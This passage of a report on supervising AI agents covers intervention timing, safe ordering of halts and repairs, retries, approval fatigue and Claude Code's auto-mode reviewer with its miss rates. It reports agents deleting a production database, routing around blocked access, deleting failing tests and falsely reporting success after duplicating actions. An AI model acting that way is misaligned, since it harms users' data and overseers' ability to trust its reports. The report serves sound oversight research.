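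Despite the accurate predictions, these interventions often did harm. On a set of questions that require several searches, one model, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded 64% of the time when left alone and at most 38.5% with the critic. Another, GLM-4.7, lost nothing under the best setting. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple sum. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils:

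change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Intervention raises the success rate only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without it, *r* is the share of those runs it rescues, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs failed without it. About 89% did, and intervention helped slightly. In the full test, it raised the same model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

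These interventions were automatic and included no explanation of what was wrong. A person can usually tell the agent which fact to change, so human corrections should spoil fewer runs. The calculation still applies, and a company can estimate *r* and *d* for its own agent. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used AI tools to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained enough evidence to justify a stop, but nobody used it. Weak evidence was therefore not the usual reason these runs continued, and raising the threshold for an alarm would not have helped the runs where the evidence went unused.

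### Correcting an agent partway through

A correction can also be badly timed because of how much the agent has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks published in April 2026. The tasks involve a forum, a coding site, an online shop, the shop's management pages and a map.

The researchers rewrote each request so that it lacked a requirement, contained a mistake or included an unnecessary condition. While an agent worked on the flawed request, the user added the missing requirement, corrected the mistake or withdrew the condition. The agent always needed this update to reach the right answer. The researchers tested six models. By default, the update came 60% of the way through the run, measured by the number of actions the agent took on the flawed request.

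When a requirement was added at that point, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. The other three models completed between 22% and 30%. Most of the successful runs finished within about ten actions after the update.

Zou and colleagues also varied the moment of the update. The table gives the share of tasks completed by three of the models.

| Model | No update | After 20% of the run | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% |
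|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 32% | 33% | 27% | 28% |

Opus did better with later updates, completing 78 tasks when the update came early and 94 when it came late. Zou and colleagues suggest that Opus reused work it had already done. Sonnet completed 8 fewer tasks with the latest updates than with the earliest, and Qwen3 completed 6 fewer. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

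The paper also concludes that weaker models cope worse as the update comes later, but the data behind this contain errors. For updates after 40%, 60% and 80% of the run, Haiku's results are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on every website. Haiku's score for updates at 60% is 28% in these data but 38% in the main results. Mistral Large 3's results at 80% are identical to Qwen3's. At least some of these rows must be copying mistakes, so the main support for the claim is DeepSeek's drop from 30% to 24%.

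In a separate test, the user sent up to three updates of mixed kinds.

| Model | No update | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

This doesn't mean that interrupting more often is better, because each task needed all three updates and an agent that received only one was still working from a flawed request. It is more useful to compare Opus's 42% after three updates with its 55% after a single added requirement, since in both cases the agent ended up with everything it needed. The difference suggests that corrections delivered in several pieces are harder for an agent to handle, although the kinds of update also differed.

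Useful information rarely derailed a run that would have succeeded without it. With an added requirement, Opus failed 1 of 22 such tasks and Sonnet 4 of 22, though Mistral failed 5 of 14. Most of these rates are well below the 56% that the critic's interventions spoiled in the household tasks. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast fits the idea that specific corrections disrupt agents less than vague ones.

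In one example, a user asked an agent for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search form, so its answer described the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated both routes. An engineer who corrects an agent should therefore check that it has also updated the work it did before the correction.

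### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone interrupts that reasoning. They gave models mathematics and programming problems, recorded how long the full reasoning took, and then interrupted it between 10% and 90% of the way through. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, three models that anyone can download.

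| What the user does | Failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demands an answer at once | "Reasoning leakage": the model goes on reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to ten times longer |
| Asks the model to hurry | "Panic": the model drops its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer | Accuracy falls by up to 30% |
| Changes the problem | "Self-doubt": the model's reasoning questions the change and continues with the old problem | Accuracy falls by up to 60% when the change comes late |

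The earlier the user demanded an immediate answer, the less accurate the answer generally was. An early stop can therefore reduce accuracy even when it leaves no linked work half done.

Changes to the problem, by contrast, generally did more damage the later they came. In runs interrupted 30% of the way through, Wu and colleagues attributed about 80% of the errors after a change to the model's self-doubt. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning, in its own voice, to confirm that the change came from the user removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions, but only partly helped on competition mathematics and programming. GPT-OSS was an exception on programming problems, where its accuracy with the added sentence barely depended on when the change came.

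Opus's better results with later updates don't necessarily contradict this. A changed number in a mathematics problem can make most of the earlier reasoning worthless, whereas an agent that has already found the right page of a website can still use that page after an update. Neither study gives an engineer a good reason to delay a correction she knows is right. An early correction prevents work that someone would later have to undo, and undoing work has its own drawbacks.

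The success rates are probably out of date, because both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues also could not interrupt the reasoning of commercial models, whose providers don't allow it. They instead had GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning as part of its answer, but they warn that this is not a faithful test.

### New information is not a command to stop

These experiments measure how well a model uses new information or answers under time pressure, not whether an agent stops acting when told to. Even the immediate demand in the study by Wu and colleagues means "stop thinking and answer", and the model has no actions to halt. *IHBench* (2026), a test for voice agents, also concerns corrections, such as when a caller cuts in to say that an address was for work, not home. Neither a high nor a low score on these tests shows whether a model would stop promptly on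 command.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent runs several commands to check the health of a server and receives an order to halt after the first or second one. The researchers count how many more commands it runs and whether its final message mentions the order. The task only reads information, so the agent can halt safely at any point and no stop can come too early. To test for early stops, researchers would have to send the order in the middle of linked steps, such as a transfer between two accounts, and check the state of both accounts as well as whether the agent halted.

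## What goes wrong when interventions come in the wrong order?

A supervisor who halts an agent often has to take other steps too, such as cutting off its access, repairing data, correcting its instructions and restarting it. Some of these steps are safe only after others.

A precedence constraint is a rule that action B is safe only after action A has changed the state. It has three parts:

- B is safe only while a certain condition holds.
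- A makes that condition true.
- Nothing makes it false again before B happens.

Suppose the engineer wants to send the shop's website back to the old database, which is safe only if the old database contains every order. She copies the newest orders into it at 14:20 and sends the traffic back at 14:30. The steps are in the right order, but the old database lacks the orders customers placed in those ten minutes. To prevent this, she has to close the shop before she copies the orders.

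In the migration, the agent has to copy, check, switch and delete in that order, and it can email the customers at any time after the switch. Only two of the 120 possible orders of these five steps are safe. A monitor's score that arrives after the merge breaks the same kind of ordering constraint.

Suppose the agent has begun deleting the old database when the engineer notices that the copy is faulty. She restores the old database from a backup without halting the agent first. The agent is still working through its list of tables, so it deletes the restored ones too. She can halt the agent and restore the database again if she copied the backup, but the deleted records are lost if she moved it into place.

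Suppose instead that she halts the agent, restores the database and resumes the run without correcting the instructions. The agent still treats the mismatched records as harmless, so it switches the traffic and deletes the old database again.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that the second mistake would be common. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated it. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements. In 34 runs the agents tried to recover on their own, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

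### A default order

These constraints suggest a default order for intervening.

| Step | What it makes true | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt the agent | The agent starts no new actions | It deletes data that the engineer has just restored |
| 2. Cut its access | Leftover processes and other copies of the agent can't act either | A second copy carries on with the deletion |
| 3. Establish the state | The engineer knows what took effect, what is half done and what is still on its way | She restores an old backup over a good database |
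| 4. Repair | The data and the agent's instructions are both correct | The agent repeats its mistake |
| 5. Resume | The agent can finish the task | The work stays unfinished |

Halting the agent comes before cutting its access because losing access is an obstacle, and an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a damaging way around it, as PocketOS's agent did. Finding out what state the system is in comes before repair because the right repair depends on that state, and because repairs can overwrite the evidence of what happened. The repairs may also need to happen in a particular order.

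The engineer should break the default order in at least four situations:

- The agent is between safe stopping points. If halting would do more damage than finishing the linked steps, she should let it finish them.
- The agent doesn't halt within a few seconds. She should cut its access at once.
- Harm continues without the agent. If customers are placing orders in a faulty database, she should close the shop before she investigates.
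- Cutting access would also remove the means of repair. She should then do the urgent part of the repair first.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced the last of these.

### The 737 MAX: trim first, then cut the power

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

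Pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Electric trim switches on the control wheel moved the stabilizer back and interrupted MCAS, but it could start again about five seconds after the pilots released them. Two cutout switches stopped MCAS by removing power from the trim motor, but this also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. When the stabilizer is far out of position and the aircraft is flying fast, the force of the air can make that wheel too hard to turn.

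The pilots therefore had to use the electric trim until the nose no longer pulled down, then cut the trim's power before MCAS started again.

MCAS contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators then had airlines give pilots Boeing's instructions for responding to MCAS, but did not require formal training. The instructions mentioned the order of the steps only in a note, which said that pilots "can" use electric trim before using the cutout switches, but did not require it.

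Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The times below come from the flight recorder, as reported in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower stabilizer setting pushes the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's readings go wrong just after take-off, and a stall warning starts shaking the captain's controls | |
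| 05:40:00 | Automatic trim pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | The pilots trim the nose up electrically | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic trim pushes the nose down again | 2.4 → 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The pilots trim up again | 0.4 → 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | A third automatic command has no effect, because the power is off | 2.3 |
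| 05:41:20 | An overspeed warning begins | Drifting down |
| 05:43:11 | The pilots briefly trim up electrically | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic trim pushes the nose down again | 2.3 → 1.0 |

The aircraft crashed at about 05:44, and all 157 people on board died.

The crew took the two steps in the right order but moved on to the second too soon. When they cut the power, the stabilizer was only about halfway back to where it had been before MCAS intervened. Their last trim input had moved it 1.9 units in about eight seconds, so moving it the rest of the way would have taken roughly ten more. This is only an estimate, because the aircraft was flying faster by then and may have needed a different setting.

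The aircraft sped up with its engines still near take-off power. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it didn't work. At 05:43:11 the electric trim moved the stabilizer, which could only have happened if the crew had switched the power back on. Restoring power also reconnected MCAS while the sensor was still giving false readings. The crew departed from the default order by restoring access before anyone had fixed the fault, although they had few other options left.

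#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's assumptions in a 2019 safety recommendation report listed on its *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* page. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and promptly counter it with the control column, the electric trim and the cutout procedure. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would trigger it, so the test pilots didn't face the other alerts that a failed sensor sets off. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses, and its recommendations included standards for displays that help pilots see which failure to deal with first.

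The Ethiopian crew had a continuous stall warning, two autopilot warnings, an anti-icing caution light, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and repeated alerts about losing height. They had to divide their attention between these alerts and a procedure that worked only in one order. The automation had also surprised them, and 35 seconds passed between the first automatic movement and the cutout call.

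#### The dispute over the crew's part

Ethiopian investigators released their final report on 23 December 2022. It blamed Boeing alone and said that MCAS had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the report neglected the crew's actions. Aviation Week reported that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The Ethiopian report left out the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step.

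The recorder data partly support the American view. The aircraft was probably still recoverable at 05:40:35, because the electric trim was working and moving the stabilizer the right way. But the NTSB's own 2019 findings suggest that Boeing could not reasonably rely on a crew to keep trimming for ten more seconds.

An engineer overseeing an agent can get into a similar position. Suppose only the agent's account can write to both databases. Once she revokes it, nobody can copy the newest orders back unless she restores it, which would let any copy of the agent that is still running act again. Creating a separate repair account before the migration starts avoids the problem.

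### Knight Capital: a repair during live trading

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty trading software. This was conventional software, not an AI agent, but it acted quickly and without approval for each trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which kept an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched this function on. When orders with the marker reached the missed server, the old function started. It should have stopped once it had filled an order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the function kept sending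 orders.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That brought back the old function on those servers too, so more customer orders triggered it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

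Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault and can work well, but at Knight it was safe only if no marked orders could reach the servers afterwards. If staff had first disconnected the system from the market, removing the code would have been a harmless mistake, and they could have compared the servers without losing money every second. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

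Staff also skipped the third step, establishing the state. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

An STPA analyst could also class the removal as an action that was wrong in that context, since the seven servers were working correctly. Calling it an error of sequence points to a more general remedy, which is to disconnect the system before trying to repair it. Staff can do that even when they don't yet know the cause and so can't tell a good repair from a bad one. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order doesn't give the time of the removal, so nobody can tell from it how much of the loss the mistake caused. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of its findings.

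### Retrying before knowing what happened

Agents often break the rule of establishing the state first when a response is unclear. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the customer but its reply got lost. The agent sees the same error either way. If it retries immediately, it may charge the customer twice. An engineer who takes over and repeats the step by hand faces the same risk.

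The usual remedy is to check first, for example by listing the customer's recent charges, and to retry only if the charge is missing. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Each task ran once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. In the main experiment, which used two small models and hid the service's confirmation, agents that retried without checking duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

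Another experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks, including a change to a database's structure. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent recovered correctly, counting only those where it had managed the task without a fault.

| When the fault occurs | Retry at once | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
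| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first made no difference when nothing had happened yet, helped a great deal when the change was complete, and rescued only one of the four tasks when the change was partway through. In the database task, some tables already existed but weren't yet in the catalogue that the agent checked. In another task, the agent could not continue because an interrupted program had left a lock file behind, and knowing the state is not enough in such a case if nobody can repair it. Sah and colleagues added checking first after their main study, and four tasks are too few for precise figures.

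#### When checking first is not enough

A check can also come too early. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes with instructions to do everything exactly once, and counted how often they duplicated an action. When only the confirmation got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and retried before the first request arrived.

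Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks the same as a lost one, so an agent that would eventually retry a lost request will also retry one that is merely slow.

Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result 99% of the time, compared with 43% for those that waited 60. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that waited an hour got the right result only 84% of the time.

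A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out only one request with each key. When every service accepted such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

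So the engineer can be misled if she halts the agent and checks the records straight away. If the agent's last request was to delete the old database, she may find the database intact, conclude that she stopped the deletion in time, and lose the database a minute later. Before checking, she should cancel the request or wait until the database service confirms that nothing is pending.

She should also check the service's own records, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. Asking a person can help too. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and agents duplicated fewer actions (13%) than when they could check for themselves (28% to 31%). But the operator was simulated and always knew what had happened, which a real engineer would have to find out.

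#### Has anyone tested the order of human interventions?

A search found no experiment that varied the order in which a person halts, restricts, repairs and resumes an agent. The experiment by Sah and colleagues comes closest, because it compares retrying at once with checking first, but its agents recovered without human intervention. The default order therefore rests on reasoning and on accidents in other fields. Those accidents provide strong evidence of what people did and when, but weaker evidence of what a different order would have achieved, because nobody can repeat the events to test it.

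### Restoring a checkpoint after the agent has acted

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which it can resume. Restoring one returns the agent's memory to that earlier point but doesn't undo emails, payments or other outside effects that came later. The restored memory doesn't include these, so the agent may repeat them unless they were recorded elsewhere.

Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint just before it emails 10,000 customers. It has sent 4,000 emails when the engineer spots a wrong link. She halts the agent, restores the checkpoint, corrects the link and resumes the run. The agent starts again with the first customer, so 4,000 people get two emails. It may be sensible to send them a correction, but the engineer should do so deliberately, with a second email that explains the first.

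Repeating a payment is more serious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which Guanlong Wu and colleagues demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. The study of the 95 failed runs could not measure how common such repeats are, because its tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in closed environments.

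The remedy is a record of outside effects that survives the restore. The program that runs the agent should write to it before each action and again after the service confirms the action. Both entries are needed because a crash between the email and a later entry would make a sent email look unsent, while an earlier entry alone would make the email look sent even if the crash came before it went out. An action with only the first entry may or may not have happened, and the engineer can check those few cases with the email service before she resumes the run.

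The record also has to match repeated requests when their wording changes. A conventional program usually sends the same request again, but a language model writes a new one, which may differ slightly. If the program derives the idempotency key from the email's text, a reworded email will get a new key and the service will send it. A key based on the email's purpose, such as "migration notice, customer 1042", stays the same. The program should assign this key, because a model may change it on a retry. If the engineer decides that a customer needs a second email, she can give it a new key.

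## Is it better to approve each step or to watch and interrupt?

An engineer can prevent many late stops by making the agent wait for her approval before each action. Or she can let it run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. The two approaches fail in different ways.

| | Approve each step | Watch and interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | Before the action | During or after it |
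| If nobody responds | The agent waits | The agent carries on |
| Typical failure | The person approves something harmful | The person steps in too late or too early |

If the engineer approves each step, she can take as long as she wants to decide, although her approval can still be out of date by the time the agent uses it. If she only watches, she has to interrupt within the time window.

### Consent and exception in aviation

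Aviation researchers call approving each step "management by consent" and watching and interrupting "management by exception". In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. They leaned more towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task.

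In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents under instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and most often missed cases in which it did more than they expected.

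The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the engineer approves a script called "remove temporary tables", and the script also removes a table the website needs. The request matches what she expects, so nothing prompts her to look for the extra deletion.

Management by exception has a different problem. Dekker and Woods studied it in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), using a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when needed. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an imagined incident in which an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting a climb. The controllers first considered taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then just sending a warning. In the end they suggested leaving the problem to the pilots.

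Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Intervening early was hard to justify and a lot of work, because nobody knew which aircraft the problem would affect, so the controllers had to direct many of them. If they waited until they knew more, they would have had time to direct only a few. The exercise was small and used still pictures of a radar screen, so it doesn't show how often controllers would step in late.

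Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. Dekker and Woods suggest that people may swing back and forth, stepping in early after a close call and then gradually later again.

They also distinguish between an anomaly, in which the process departs from normal, and an exception, in which whoever is handling the anomaly isn't coping. A failed test is an anomaly, and agents fix many of those themselves. The engineer should interrupt when the agent handles it badly, for example by deleting the test.

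### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve its actions manually and how often they interrupt it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

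A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The most common reasons for interrupting were:

- to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%);
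- the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%);
- the user had enough help to carry on alone (7%);
- the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing (7%);
- the requirements had changed (5%).

Only the first two are likely to include many attempts to stop a mistake, and even those include cases where the user had left something out or grown impatient.

Later figures also show people approving fewer individual steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. A user's prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who have to approve every command are therefore judging the part of the work that they have mostly handed over.

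By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *AI Agent Autonomy*, the newsletter jellyfishresearch found that the longest-running 0.1% of agents worked for more than an hour and that over 80% of long turns had little supervision.

Many people mix the two approaches. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, 40% let it run with little monitoring, and 31% review its changes step by step. One practitioner said that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

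### Do experienced users oversee agents well?

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent actively. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran uninterrupted.

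The rate could also rise without any improvement in oversight:

- Someone who approves each action can object by refusing. Once she stops approving, she has to interrupt instead, so the same number of objections produces more interruptions.
- Longer turns leave more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, the rate per turn will double even if the rate per minute stays the same.
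- Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges.
- The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the trend went the other way. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help, not because they had become worse supervisors.

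The more serious gap is that Anthropic counted interruptions rather than errors, so the figures don't show how long an error had gone on before someone interrupted, or how many errors nobody interrupted. Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting. The sessions all come from one product, used mostly for programming, where tests make mistakes easier to find than in many other kinds of work.

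The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tested this more directly by having 36 people check code with silent defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects they fixed, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that skill in the work being checked matters more than experience with the agent.

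On the tasks where people fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading or thinking, which a count of interruptions would not measure.

Experience can also make reviewers less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code agents submitted to open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Over the same period, approvals of human-written code fell. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust alone. But a higher approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers accepted more bad code.

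### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is reviewers' tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic consider it a core weakness of approving each action. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attackers to exploit it, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests.

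Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

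The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an engineer would be with her company's database. Even so, the low rate at the start suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

Prompts also often don't show what an action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt was uninformative. It might show a command to run a script but not what the script contained. Like the pilots in the consent experiment, these users approved an action without seeing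 everything it would do.

People push back more when they can judge what they are approving. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. But a plan describes the work at the level where users make most of their decisions, and rejecting it wastes little effort because the agent hasn't started. In interviews with 17 developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* likewise found that much of their oversight happened before the agent acted, through setting limits and planning together.

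### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The February study therefore describes the product before this change, when new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

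Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out how auto mode decides. Leaving aside some exceptions, it works through three steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. The agent may read files, and edit those in its working folder, without a review.
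3. The second model reviews everything else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the review. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

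When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way.

The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. The table shows how many dangerous actions the full system missed in four tests, which used different versions.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
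| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

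In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a human had approved, and humans blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Adding human review of every command to auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. This is strong evidence against routine clicking as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against careful review. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

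Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

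Auto mode's main timing advantage is that it checks an action before it runs, without waiting for a person. That would help even when an agent does its damage in nine seconds, as one did when it deleted PocketOS's database, provided the model flagged the action as dangerous.

Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is management by exception. Dekker and Woods point out that an alarm with a fixed threshold can bring a person into the middle of a problem they haven't been following. They recommend that the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having, so that its supervisor can look into the problem earlier. Claude Code does notify the user of each ordinary block, which gives an attentive user some warning.

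A user can also tell the agent to wait for a review before a certain step. Auto mode then blocks that step until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the review has happened. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction not to delete emails. Compaction can't remove a permission rule in the settings.

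### When the agent stops to ask

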